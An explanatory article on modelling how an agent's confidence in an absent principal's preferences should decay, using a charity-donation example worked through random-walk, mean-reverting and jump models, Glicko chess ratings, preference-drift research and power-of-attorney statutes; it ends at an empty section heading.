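# How an agent's confidence about an absent principal's preferences should decay

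## What does it mean to lose confidence in an absent person's preferences?

People and software often act for someone they cannot consult. A relative may manage the finances of someone at sea, or a program may keep placing orders while its owner travels. Both rely on the last information they had about that person's wishes, which becomes less reliable over time because people change their minds and their circumstances change. Mathematics can partly answer how quickly this happens and when to stop relying on the information.

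No established theory fully covers how confidence in an absent person's preferences should decay, but several fields have developed parts of one while working on similar problems. Control engineers worked out how to track a moving object between sensor readings. Designers of chess rating systems had to decide how much a player's old results reveal about their current strength. Statisticians developed ways to give old data less weight than new data. Some research on bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, deals with rewards that change over time. Applying any of these results to an absent person requires assuming that preferences change in roughly the same way as the tracked object's position, the chess player's strength or the rewards.

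The problem has become practical because software now acts for people over long periods. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents that run indefinitely and act without direct supervision. Such an agent sleeps most of the time. When an event wakes it, it works for a while, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. What it saved weeks ago may be its only evidence of what its owner wants. Kiran Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer and may wait two days for a manager to approve a price, then three weeks for the goods. Prakash worries mainly about crashes and about suppliers raising the price in the meantime, but three weeks is also long enough for the manager to want something else.

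### Principal, agent and posterior

An agent is a person, firm or program that acts on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or a group. An absence is a period in which the agent receives no evidence from the principal about what the principal wants. Distance matters little, since a principal on another continent may send corrections every morning and one in the next room may never see the agent's work. Silence can also be evidence if, for example, an owner reads the receipts each month and could easily object. Saying nothing is then a weak sign of approval, so the silence is not strictly an absence.

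The preference state is what the principal actually wants at a given time. The agent cannot observe it directly and must infer it from evidence such as instructions, past choices and complaints. Besides a best guess, the agent needs to know how far off that guess might be, so the models represent its knowledge as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each thing the principal might want. The posterior is the distribution based on all the evidence so far.

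One small example can explain most of the theory. An owner asks an agent to make a monthly donation to one of two charities, A or B, and then goes out of contact. The agent has been donating to A. The choice between the charities depends only on the margin, which is how much more the owner values a donation to A than the same donation to B. The margin is positive if the owner prefers A and negative if the owner prefers B.

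At last contact, the agent's posterior for the margin was a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the probability lay within one standard deviation of the mean, between 0.5 and 1.5. The owner's preference would flip at zero, two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies below that point. So on the day of last contact there was already about one chance in 44 that the owner preferred B. This doubt came from the agent's imperfect evidence, since nothing had changed yet.

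### A filter with nothing to filter

A filter is a procedure for updating a posterior as time passes and evidence arrives. *A Step by Step Mathematical Derivation and Tutorial on Kalman Filters* (2019) describes the aim as quantifying "a degree of belief in the state" at each moment, given all the data up to then. The procedure alternates between two steps.

The prediction step carries the posterior forward in time without new evidence. Leave the size of the margin aside for a moment and suppose the agent is 90% sure that its owner prefers A. Suppose also that in any month an owner has a 5% chance of changing sides, in either direction. There are two ways for the owner to prefer A next month: by preferring A now and staying (0.90 × 0.95) or by preferring B now and switching (0.10 × 0.05). The total is 0.86, so one prediction step has taken the agent from 90% to 86%. The general rule, which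 mathematicians call the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, is the same sum taken over every possible preference state:

p(state now | old evidence) = ∑ p(state now | earlier state) × p(earlier state | old evidence)

When the state can take any value on a scale, as the margin can, an integral replaces the sum.

The update step uses Bayes' rule to incorporate new evidence. The agent multiplies the probability of each preference state by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that state were true, and then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the owner sends a letter praising B. An owner who prefers B would write such a letter with probability 0.3, and an owner who prefers A with probability 0.1. The products are 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.042 for B and 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.086 for A. After rescaling, the agent's confidence in A has fallen from 86% to 67%.

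*Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind both steps for the standard case. The next state depends only on the current state, not on how it was reached, and each piece of evidence depends only on the state at the time. These assumptions are often defensible for a vehicle but less safe for a person. Someone who switched charities last month may be unusually likely to switch back, or unusually reluctant to, and a filter that stores only the current preference would miss either tendency. The usual fix is to add the missing history to the state, which makes the model larger.

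During an absence, the agent has no new observations for the update step. It can only repeat the prediction step, so the posterior changes only according to the assumed model of change. *Bayesian Inference for Jump-Diffusion Approximations of Biochemical Reaction Networks* (2023) describes this situation for chemical reactions, where the distribution at the end of an interval "without any observation" follows from the distribution at the start and the model of how the system moves.

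When a principal is absent, how fast an agent's confidence in their preferences decays depends entirely on what the agent assumed about change before the absence began. If its model treats preferences as fixed, it will hold exactly the same posterior after ten years as after ten minutes. If it assumes rapid change, it will soon treat good information as worthless. The agent may have learned something beforehand about how changeable the principal is, but it will get no evidence during the absence to correct a wrong rate.

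### Three meanings of "confidence"

Saying that the agent "loses confidence" can mean that its posterior over the principal's preferences has become wider, that the option it chooses is less likely to be the one the principal prefers, or that acting on its estimate has a higher expected loss.

The spread of the posterior, measured by its standard deviation, shows how uncertain the agent is about the margin and doesn't depend on any choice. The other two quantities do, and both have standard names in ranking and selection, a branch of statistics and simulation that studies how to pick the best of several options from noisy samples. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) defines the probability of correct selection as the chance that the option that looks best is actually best. The expected opportunity cost is the average difference in value between the best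 option and the selected one.

In the donation example the expected loss works as follows. If the owner prefers A, paying A loses nothing. If the owner prefers B by some amount, paying A loses that amount. The expected loss averages these outcomes over the whole posterior. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, study a two-option problem of the same form, in which one option has an uncertain, normally distributed value and the other a known value of zero. For a margin with a positive mean m and standard deviation s, the expected loss from choosing A is

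s × Ψ(m/s), where Ψ(z) = φ(z) − z × Φ(−z).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the share of its area below −z. At last contact m/s was 2, which gives Ψ(2) = 0.0540 − 2 × 0.0228, or about 0.0085. The expected loss was therefore about 0.004, compared with an expected advantage of 1 from paying A. The loss was small because there was only about a 2.3% chance that the owner preferred B, and in those cases the preference averaged only about 0.19.

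The table applies the same formulas to other posteriors. All the figures are calculated from the normal model rather than measured from anybody's preferences.

| Situation | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Chance that B is preferred | Expected loss from paying A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last contact | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| Absence has doubled the spread | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 |
| Spread has doubled again | 1 | 2 | 30.9% | 0.40 |
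| And again | 1 | 4 | 40.1% | 1.15 |
| Last contact, plus a lukewarm remark about A | 0.5 | 0.35 | 7.9% | 0.013 |
| Last contact, with a hundred times the value at stake | 100 | 50 | 2.3% | 0.42 |

The first doubling of the spread multiplies the chance of error by seven and the expected loss by about twenty. After that the two part company. The chance of error creeps towards 50% and can never pass it, because a bell curve centred on 1 always has more than half its area above zero. The expected loss keeps climbing, eventually in rough proportion to the spread. Between the third row and the fourth the chance of error rises by less than a third while the expected loss nearly triples. (A real person's preference between two charities presumably has limits, so the fourth row may exaggerate.)

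Evidence can also make the agent more certain about the margin and less certain about the choice. The lukewarm remark in the fifth row pointed to a margin of zero and was as informative as everything the agent knew before, so Bayes' rule puts the new mean halfway between 1 and 0. The standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, but the chance that the agent is paying the wrong charity more than triples.

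The measures also differ when the stakes rise. If every value is multiplied by a hundred, the expected loss is a hundred times larger, but the chance of error is still 2.3%. If an agent reports only that it is "97.7% sure", its owner can't tell whether the stakes are low or high.

The agent also can't store only the 97.7% and discard the rest of the posterior, because that probability alone doesn't determine how it should decay. Suppose two agents measure value in the same units. One's posterior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so both start with a 2.3% chance of error. If the same absence adds 0.75 to each variance (the square of the standard deviation), the first agent's chance of error rises to 15.9% and the second's to 6.5%.

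Chick and colleagues favour basing decisions on the combined cost of gathering information and making a wrong choice, and minimising that total. They object to a fixed standard of accuracy because nobody can say where to set it without knowing what observations cost. A 5% error rate might be too strict if each observation costs $100,000 and too lax if it costs a fraction of a cent. The argument carries over well to an agent that could reach its owner with some effort, but it requires a common unit. A firm can use money, and Chick and colleagues suggest that a clinical trial could count patients who receive the worse treatment. An agent acting for a private person may have no accepted way to weigh an interrupted holiday against a misdirected donation. In that case a probability is easier to state and check, even if it leaves out the stakes.

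In the first four rows of the table, the mean stays at 1, so paying A remains the better bet however wide the posterior becomes. Falling confidence alone is therefore never a reason for this agent to pay B. It matters once the agent has another option, such as holding the money back or trying to reach the owner. The terms of that option determine when the agent should stop acting on its estimate.

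### Confidence and authority

An agent needs permission to act on a principal's wishes, even when it is right about them. Under the law on powers of attorney, documents by which one person authorises another to act, that permission can outlast the agent's knowledge of those wishes. The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) provides that an agent's authority continues "notwithstanding a lapse of time" since the principal signed, unless the document provides otherwise. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5-502* has a similar rule for durable powers, which remain valid if the principal becomes incapacitated. An agent in either state could hold valid authority for twenty years while its knowledge of the principal's wishes became completely out of date.

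An agent can also lose authority while its information is still good. In Washington, a power of attorney ends by default when the principal becomes incapacitated, and the statute's definition of incapacity includes people who cannot manage their affairs because they are outside the United States and unable to return. An owner stranded abroad last week may have left fresh instructions, but the agent's authority still lapses unless the document says it should survive. An agent who acts in good faith without knowing of the incapacity still binds the principal. Under the 2006 model act, as it appears in the South Dakota Legislature's bill *An Act to adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, the power instead survives incapacity unless the document expressly ends it. Neither rule depends on how good the agent's information is. The model act also lets an agent make gifts only if the document expressly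 grants that power, so an agent without it could be 97.7% sure that its owner wants to support charity A and still have no right to send the money.

An agent's legal duties do depend on what the agent knows. The Washington statute requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known by the agent" and otherwise to serve the principal's best interest. The provision sets no age at which an expectation stops counting as known, and a model of decaying confidence would have to fill that gap.

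These statutes concern people and legal entities, so they apply to software only by analogy. But the same separation appears in the design of software agents. Anthropic lists memory and permissions as different components of an always-on agent, so a permission to make payments can stay in force long after the stored record of what the owner wanted has gone out of date.

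## How does uncertainty grow if preferences drift gradually?

The prediction step needs a rule for how preferences change. The simplest rule for gradual change is a random walk, in which the owner's margin moves a little each month. It is as likely to move towards A as towards B, and each move is unrelated to the ones before it. For example, the owner might read an article that makes charity A look slightly better, then hear a friend praise B.

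### The random walk

Let q be the standard deviation of one month's move. After t months the margin is the margin at last contact plus t moves. Each move averages zero, so the expected margin doesn't change. The variances of independent quantities add up, so every month contributes another q². If m and s are the agent's mean and standard deviation at last contact, then after t months

mean = m

variance = s² + q²t

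These are the simplest form of the prediction formulas in the Kalman filter, the standard filter for normally distributed quantities. *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (Gultekin and Paisley, 2015) applies them to people's taste in films. The paper treats taste as changing continuously, so t can be any length of time.

The typical change grows with the square root of time, because some of the moves cancel out. If the margin typically moves by 0.3 in one month, it typically moves by 0.6 in four months. The units of q are therefore value per square-root month.

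Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.3 in the donation example. At last contact the mean was 1 and the variance was 0.25. After six months the variance is 0.25 + 0.09 × 6 = 0.79, which gives a standard deviation of 0.89, and the chance that the owner now prefers B has risen from 2.3% to 13%. After twelve months the variance is 1.33 and the chance is 19%. The expected loss from paying A rises from 0.004 at last contact to 0.06 after six months and 0.12 after twelve.

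The standard deviation takes a little over eight months to double. Doubling again takes almost three more years, and a third doubling takes another eleven.

Better information at the start helps little. If the agent had known the owner's margin exactly at last contact, the chance of error after a year would be 17% instead of 19%, because drift adds as much variance in less than three months as the agent's estimate had at the start.

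### A pull towards an average

The variance of a random walk grows without limit. After a century, the standard deviation in the example would be over ten times the original margin, which is implausible for a preference between two charities. A mean-reverting model avoids this by pulling the margin back towards a long-run average, μ, and the pull gets stronger the further the margin is from μ.

The usual version is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In each short interval the gap between the margin and μ shrinks by a fraction κ per month, and a random move is added as before. After t months

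mean = μ + (m − μ)e^(−κt)

variance = s²e^(−2κt) + (q²/2κ)(1 − e^(−2κt))

In the mean formula, the expected gap shrinks exponentially. In the variance formula, the first term is what remains of the agent's original uncertainty. Its exponent has a factor of 2 because halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The second term is the sum of the contributions from moves during the absence. A move made u months ago has since shrunk to e^(−κu) of its original size, so its contribution to the variance has shrunk to e^(−2κu) of its original value.

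The expected gap has a half-life of ln 2/κ months, and the variance levels off at q²/(2κ). The agent's variance rises towards that level if it starts lower. If it starts higher, the agent becomes more certain during the absence, because the pull brings extreme margins back.

What the agent still knows after a long absence depends on which average the owner's preferences drift back toward. If it is the population average, the posterior approaches the baseline, which is what the agent would believe about a typical person, and everything it learned about this owner eventually becomes useless. If it is the owner's own long-run average, an agent that knows that average keeps that knowledge however long the absence lasts. For example, someone who has supported animal charities for twenty years may give to earthquake relief for a few months and then return to animals.

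The table compares the models. All of them use q = 0.3, and those with a pull have a half-life of twelve months. The population average is zero, meaning the charities are equally popular. The owner's own average is 1, and the agent knows it.

| Months since last contact | Random walk | Pull towards the population average | Pull towards the owner's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
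| 6 | 13.0% | 16.2% | 8.2% |
| 12 | 19.3% | 26.7% | 10.7% |
| 24 | 26.0% | 38.6% | 12.3% |
| 60 | 33.7% | 48.6% | 12.9% |

*Chance that the owner now prefers B, calculated from the formulas above.*

A pull towards the population average makes the posterior narrower than a random walk does, but it also makes the agent more likely to be wrong. After a year the standard deviation is 0.80 instead of 1.15, but the mean has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The mean can also change sign, which can't happen under a random walk. If the typical person preferred B by 0.5, the agent's best guess would switch to B after about 19 months of silence.

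The last column is optimistic because it assumes the agent knows the owner's long-run average exactly, which would rarely be true. If the agent's estimate of that average had a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of error would level off at about 15% instead of 13%. To learn the average, the agent needs evidence from different times. Ten messages sent over two years are much better evidence of what the owner usually wants than ten sent in one afternoon, which mostly reflect what the owner wanted then.

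Software can also estimate the pull from data. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes an earlier recommender system whose Kalman filter modeled every user's tastes as a random walk. The paper's own method fits a separate rule for how each user's tastes change, and that rule can include a pull.

### Chess players who stop playing

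The Elo chess rating system, which the United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960, models a player's skill as constant between games and has no explicit measure of uncertainty, according to *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025). It therefore treats a player who returns after ten years like one who played last week.

The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s to add the missing measure of uncertainty. Each player has a rating and a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of the system's estimate of that player's strength. An exact calculation would be too slow for tens of thousands of players, so *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) gives a simpler approximation.

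Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the original rule for the passage of time. After each rating period, such as a month, the new RD is √(RD² + c²), with a maximum of 350. For a player who stays away for t periods, this becomes

RD after t periods = √(RD² + c²t), up to 350

This is the random walk formula with c in place of q. The rating itself doesn't change during the absence.

FICS, the Free Internet Chess Server, applies essentially the same rule when a player returns, using the time since that player's last game, so it doesn't need to update absent players every day. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) describes the general version of this shortcut, in which a program retrieves a player's last posterior and carries it across the whole gap in one step. An agent that models its owner's preferences as a random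 walk could do the same by storing a mean, a standard deviation and a date.

The constant c determines how fast the RD grows. The English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012) explains c in terms of how long it takes an inactive player's rating to become as uncertain as an unrated player's, which has an RD of 350. Suppose a regular player has an RD of 50 and the organisers think it should take 100 months to reach 350. Then c² = (350² − 50²)/100 = 1,200, so c is about 35. The player's RD would be 61 after one month, 180 after 25 months, 250 after 50 months and 350 after 100. A player who started with an RD of 150 would reach 350 after 83 months, so tripling the starting RD shortens the time by only a sixth.

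In Glicko's formula, a player's expected score moves closer to 50% as their RD grows. Suppose a player is rated 200 points above an opponent whose strength is known exactly. If the stronger player's RD is 50, their expected score is 76%, counting a draw as half a win. If their RD is 350, it falls to 68%.

The cap treats someone who has been away long enough as exactly as hard to predict as a newcomer, and never harder. Uncertainty has no such limit under a random walk, but it does under a mean-reverting process. Mean reversion would also move the rating back towards the population average, whereas Glicko leaves it unchanged. Glicko is slightly inconsistent here, because a former champion keeps a high rating but ends up with a newcomer's RD. If old ratings still help to tell strong players from weak ones, returning players should on average be easier to predict than newcomers, and their RDs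 should level off below the cap. For an absent owner, copying Glicko would mean keeping the old best guess forever while treating it as no more precise than a guess about a stranger.

The growth rate can also be estimated from data. For a chess forecasting contest, Glickman let the monthly increase in variance depend on a player's rating and current RD, partly because stronger players might have steadier strength, and chose the values that best predicted later games. The fitted formula was close to the original rule. The variance added each month differs by only about 7% between a player rated 1500 with an RD of 50 and one rated 2500 with an RD of 250. In his worked example, one player's RD rises from 71.0 to 73.3 in a month. If the variance kept growing at that rate, the RD would take more than fourteen years to reach 250, the value he fitted for unrated players. Chess strength apparently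 changes slowly, but these results aren't evidence of how long preferences last.

### Moods and lasting changes

What people say they like also varies from day to day, and an agent that mistakes these fluctuations for lasting change will set q too high. Koren (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, separated the two using more than 100 million film ratings by Netflix customers. Part of the model described how generous each customer was with stars, using a fixed level, a slow drift and an adjustment for each day.

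Koren measured the typical error of the predictions, in stars, on ratings that each customer gave later. With everything fixed, the error was 0.9799. Allowing the popularity of films to change reduced it to 0.9771, and adding slow drift in customers' generosity reduced it to 0.9731. The daily adjustments then reduced it to 0.9605, an improvement nearly twice as large as the other two combined.

Nobody can know a customer's mood on a future date, so Koren's model sets the daily adjustment to zero when it makes predictions. The adjustment still helps because the model can attribute unusually high ratings on one past day to that day, without changing its long-term estimate. Koren suggests that such days may reflect a good mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. The model splits tastes, such as a preference for thrillers, into the same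 three parts.

A short calculation shows how badly an agent can go wrong without this separation. Suppose that the owner's lasting margin follows a random walk with q = 0.3, and that each day's mood adds a temporary fluctuation with a standard deviation of w. The agent observes the margin on two days t months apart. The variance of the difference is

q²t + 2w²

The fluctuation counts twice because it affects both observations. If the agent attributes the whole difference to drift, its estimate of q² will be too high by 2w²/t. With w = 0.3, it will estimate q as 0.52 from monthly observations and 0.9 from weekly ones, which is three times the true value. Using the weekly estimate, after a year of absence it would put the chance that the owner prefers B at 38%, when the right figure for the lasting preference is 19%. Observing the owner more often makes the error worse, because preferences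 drift less between observations but fluctuate just as much.

To avoid this, the agent can compare changes over short and long gaps. Lasting drift grows with the length of the gap, while daily fluctuation adds the same amount to every gap. If the agent plots the variance of the changes against the time between observations, the slope of the line estimates q² and its height at zero estimates 2w². Errors in reading the owner's wishes act like moods, so this method also removes them from the estimate of drift.

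Even after an agent has separated out the moods, one value of q may not suit everyone. Gultekin and Paisley tested their random walk on Netflix ratings, with one drift rate for all users and another for all films. Allowing for drift reduced the prediction error from 0.8682 to 0.8540 in the smallest version of their model, but most individual users showed no clear change in taste. A shared rate that is right on average would make an agent become uncertain too quickly about most users' preferences and too slowly about those of the few who change.

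Different parts of one person's preferences may also drift at different rates. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (Zafari, Moser and Baarslag, 2018) modelled several parts separately, including how generously someone rates, which features matter and which kinds of film they favour. Which parts drifted most depended heavily on the dataset. An owner's overall generosity may change quickly while their ranking of the two charities hardly changes, so the agent would need a different q for each decision.

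### When the steps are not independent, symmetric or small

The simple variance formula holds only if each move is unrelated to the last. But changes of mind can build on each other, as when someone who has begun to doubt a charity looks for more reasons to doubt it. If each month's move has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, the variance over a long absence grows about three times as fast as it would with unrelated moves. In the donation example, the chance of error after a year would be 29% instead of 19%. If moves tend to reverse each other, with a correlation of −0.5, the variance grows about a third as fast as with unrelated moves.

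When an agent acts for many people, their preferences may also change together. Duffield and colleagues assume that each player's skill changes independently of everyone else's. If the same were true of owners' preferences, the agent could expect its mistakes to balance out. Koren's Netflix data contain a clear exception to independence, a jump in the average rating from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004. A scandal at charity A could likewise turn many owners against it in the same week, and the agent would be wrong about all of them at once.

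Symmetric drift leaves the mean where it was at last contact, but some changes are predictable. Zafari and colleagues give the example of a viewer who moves from romantic or action films towards drama with age. If the owner's preference for A fades by 0.05 a month on top of the random drift, the mean falls to 0.4 after a year and the chance of error rises to 36%. An agent with good evidence of such a trend should include it in its estimate, but it will often lack that evidence. Koren, for example, chose not to extrapolate users' future changes because there was too little data about each user to do so well.

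The assumption of small steps probably does the most harm when it fails. With q = 0.3, a single month's move would wipe out a margin of 1 only about once in 190 years, but real people can drop a charity the day they read that its director stole the money. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, raised the same problem for models that fix the variance of the steps, which do not allow for sudden changes in ability. His *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000) describes a rating system in which surprising results increase the uncertainty about a player. An absent owner produces no results, so the agent has to allow for sudden changes before the absence begins.

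## How does uncertainty grow if preferences change suddenly?

An agent can allow for sudden changes by using a jump model. The owner's margin stays exactly where it is until a change arrives, and then it takes a new value at once. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per month that a change arrives, given that none has arrived yet. If λ is constant, then

P(no change in t months) = e^(−λt)

Statisticians call this the survival function. With λ = 0.05, the preference has a 95% chance of surviving one month, 74% of surviving six and 55% of surviving a year. The average wait for a change is 20 months.

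The model also needs a rule for what the owner wants after a change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, make the simplest assumption, which is that the new state has nothing to do with the old one. For an owner, this means redrawing the margin from the baseline, as if a stranger had taken the owner's place. The old evidence becomes worthless at the moment of the change, but the absent agent doesn't know whether that moment has come. Its posterior is therefore a mixture:

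posterior after t months = e^(−λt) × (posterior at last contact) + (1 − e^(−λt)) × baseline

A second or third change makes no difference, because redrawing from the baseline twice is the same as doing it once.

Economists use a similar mixture to forecast interest rates. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) take a weighted average of a forecast that assumes no new break and forecasts for each possible date of a new break. On US Treasury bill rates, this beat methods that ignored future breaks, particularly at long horizons. They estimate the distribution of post-break values from earlier breaks in the same series. An agent that had seen its owner's preferences change several times could similarly use the past preferences to estimate the distribution of new ones.

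### The shape of the posterior

Suppose the owner strongly prefers charity A. At last contact, the margin follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The baseline is a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. After six months, 74% of the probability is still in the original curve, which is no wider than before, and the other 26% is in the baseline curve. A random walk with q = 0.3 would instead have widened the whole curve to a standard deviation of 0.89. So under the jump model, the agent's information is probably as good as it was at last contact, but there is about a one in four chance that it is useless.

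The mean of the mixture does not show this, because it falls from 2 to 1.48 in six months, exactly as it would under a mean-reverting process with κ = 0.05. *BONE* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches in a survey of methods for changing environments. A mean-reverting filter blends the old estimate with the baseline at every step, while a jump filter allows for either keeping the old estimate whole or resetting it. Even with the same mean on every date and the same long-run spread, the mean-reverting process gives a 2.7% chance after six months that the owner prefers B, while the jump model gives 13%.

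### How much time a strong preference buys

The table compares a random walk with full-redraw jumps for this owner. On the day of last contact, the chance that the owner prefers B is about one in 32,000.

| Months since last contact | Random walk (q = 0.3) | Jumps (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 13.0% |
| 12 | 4.1% | 22.6% |
| 24 | 9.9% | 34.9% |
| 60 | 20.0% | 47.5% |

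*Chance that the owner now prefers B, calculated from the two models.*

For the weaker preference used earlier, with a mean of 1, the two models give similar results at first. After six months, the random walk gives 13.0% and the jump model gives 14.6%. Doubling the mean to 2 cuts the random walk's figure by a factor of ten but barely changes the jump model's.

The same thing shows up in how long the agent can wait if it wants to stop once the chance of error reaches 10%. Doubling the margin extends the wait from 4 months to 24 under the random walk, but only from 3.5 months to 4.5 under jumps, and no larger margin can extend it further. A drifting preference has to cover the whole distance to zero, which takes time roughly proportional to the square of that distance, while a jump can cross any distance at once.

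After six months, the chance of error is about eleven times higher under jumps than under drift, and the expected loss from paying A is 27 times higher (0.10 against 0.004). The loss rises more because an owner's preference that has drifted past zero is usually still close to it, whereas a jump can move it far onto B's side.

These figures depend heavily on how the new preference is drawn. With a symmetric baseline, half of all changes leave the owner still preferring A. If 80% of people preferred A, the six-month figure would fall from 13% to 5%. If every change reversed the preference, it would instead be 23%. *PEARL* (2026), a study of learning methods for changing user preferences, simulates change this way in its main experiments.

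People who change their minds probably keep part of their earlier preference. *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) uses a model in which the state after a break depends partly on the state before it. Suppose each change halves the owner's margin and adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.87, which keeps the long-run spread at 1. The chance of error at six months is then 9.6% for a margin of 1 and 4.1% for a margin of 2. As under drift, the agent can rely on a strong preference for longer than a weak one, but the difference is much smaller.

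An owner may also switch among a few familiar sets of preferences. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) models a user as switching between types that the system has learned from earlier data, with a fixed probability for each switch. Its algorithms never reset, because what the system knows about each type still holds after a switch. If an agent knows that its owner alternates between animal charities and disaster relief, a change makes it uncertain only about which one the owner currently favors.

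### When the hazard rate is itself uncertain

So far the agent has known the hazard λ exactly, which is unrealistic for something that happens every couple of years. Suppose instead that half of all owners are fickle, with a hazard of 0.09 a month, and half are steady, with a hazard of 0.01. The average is still 0.05. After a year, 34% of the fickle owners' preferences and 89% of the steady owners' have survived, so an agent that can't tell which kind of owner it has should put the chance that a preference has survived at 61%, compared with 55% for a known hazard of 0.05. After five years it should put the chance at 28%, compared with 5%, because almost every preference that survives that long belongs to a steady owner.

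A gamma distribution extends this from two types to a continuous range. It covers positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, with a mean of α/β. The agent averages the survival function over every possible hazard:

P(no change in t months) = ∫ e^(−λt) × [β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)] dλ = (β/(β + t))^α

Multiplying the gamma density by e^(−λt) changes its rate from β to β + t but leaves its normalizing constant unchanged. The integral therefore equals the original constant divided by the constant for rate β + t. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives this formula for the probability that a promised reward is still available after a delay.

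Survival then follows a power law. With α = 1 and β = 20 months, the average hazard is again 0.05, but survival is 62.5% after 12 months and 25% after 60. Doubling the absence from 60 months to 120 only reduces survival to 14%. With a known hazard, the same doubling reduces it from 5% to 0.25%.

When α = 1, the prior produces a hyperbolic curve, of the kind psychologists use to describe how people value delayed rewards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) credits this result to Sozou (1998). If the shape parameter α increases while the mean stays fixed, the curve approaches the exponential of the constant-hazard model, as *Why wait?* (2026) notes.

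An agent moves towards that limit by watching its owner. Under this model, each observed change adds 1 to α and each month of observation adds 1 to β. If the agent starts with α = 1 and β = 20 and then sees two changes in 40 months, it ends with α = 3 and β = 60. The average hazard is still 0.05, but the agent is more certain of it.

| What the agent knows about the hazard | Survival after 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
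|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.05 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| Average 0.05, after watching two changes (α = 3, β = 60) | 58% | 36% | 12.5% |
| Average 0.05, before watching (α = 1, β = 20) | 62.5% | 45% | 25% |

The counting rule assumes that the agent can see when changes happen. If it has to infer them from noisy evidence, it must estimate the changes and their rate together. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) developed a method for this in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*.

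Schultheis and colleagues also show that the expected hazard falls to α/(β + t) once t months have passed without a change. Someone waiting for a reward can see that it is still on offer and reasonably infer that the risk is low. An absent owner's agent can't see whether the preference has changed, so only news that it has survived would justify lowering the agent's estimate of λ. If the owner got in touch after a year and confirmed the old preference, the expected hazard for the agent in the last row of the table (α = 1, β = 20) would drop from 0.05 to 0.031, and the chance of the preference surviving another year would rise from 62.5% to 73%.

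### Events matter more than the calendar

If the hazard is constant, a preference the owner has held for twenty years is as likely to change next month as one formed last week. Koop and Potter object that a constant hazard always makes short-lived regimes more probable than longer ones, and they use a model in which the chance of a break can rise with the time since the last one. For example, someone who reviews their donations every January is very unlikely to change their mind about them in June. Adams and MacKay's method allows any such pattern, because it uses a hazard function that gives the chance of a change for each length of time since the last one.

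For many preferences, though, what happens to the owner probably matters more than the age of the preference. A new job or a serious illness can change what a person wants in a week. The survival function can include such events, because for any pattern of hazard it is

P(no change in t months) = e^(−total hazard accumulated over t months)

If an event has probability p of changing the preference, it multiplies survival by 1 − p. Suppose the background hazard is 0.01 a month and a job change has a 30% chance of changing the owner's mind (both figures are illustrative). Survival after twelve months is then 89% without a job change and 62% with one, since the job change reduces survival by the same factor as about three years of background hazard.

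News of this kind can reach an agent during an absence, since it needn't come from the owner or mention charities. An agent that would certainly have heard of a job change can use the 89% figure if it hears of none. An agent that receives no news of any kind has to average over whether the job has changed. If job changes happen every four years on average, the chance that the preference survives twelve months is then 82%, between the two figures above.

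The agent may also be unsure how strongly this owner reacts to change. *A new paradigm of mortality modeling via individual vitality dynamics* (2024) gives the formula for a similar problem in human mortality, where risk follows a known pattern over time but is scaled by an unknown multiplier for each person. If the multiplier follows a gamma distribution, the power law from the previous section still holds, with accumulated exposure in place of elapsed time. In the example, a quiet month counts as one unit of exposure and a job change as 36. With α = 1 and β = 100, the probability that a preference survives a year with a job change is 68% instead of 62%.

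A calendar-based hazard leaves out news that could signal a change. Adams and MacKay ran their method on daily Dow Jones returns from July 1972 to June 1975, looking for sudden changes in volatility. They assumed a change was equally likely every day and happened once every 250 business days on average. Their chart marks the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation, but the algorithm used only the returns. It gave the day the embargo began the same prior chance of a change as any other day, though a forecaster who followed the news could have raised that chance.

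### Several preferences changing at once

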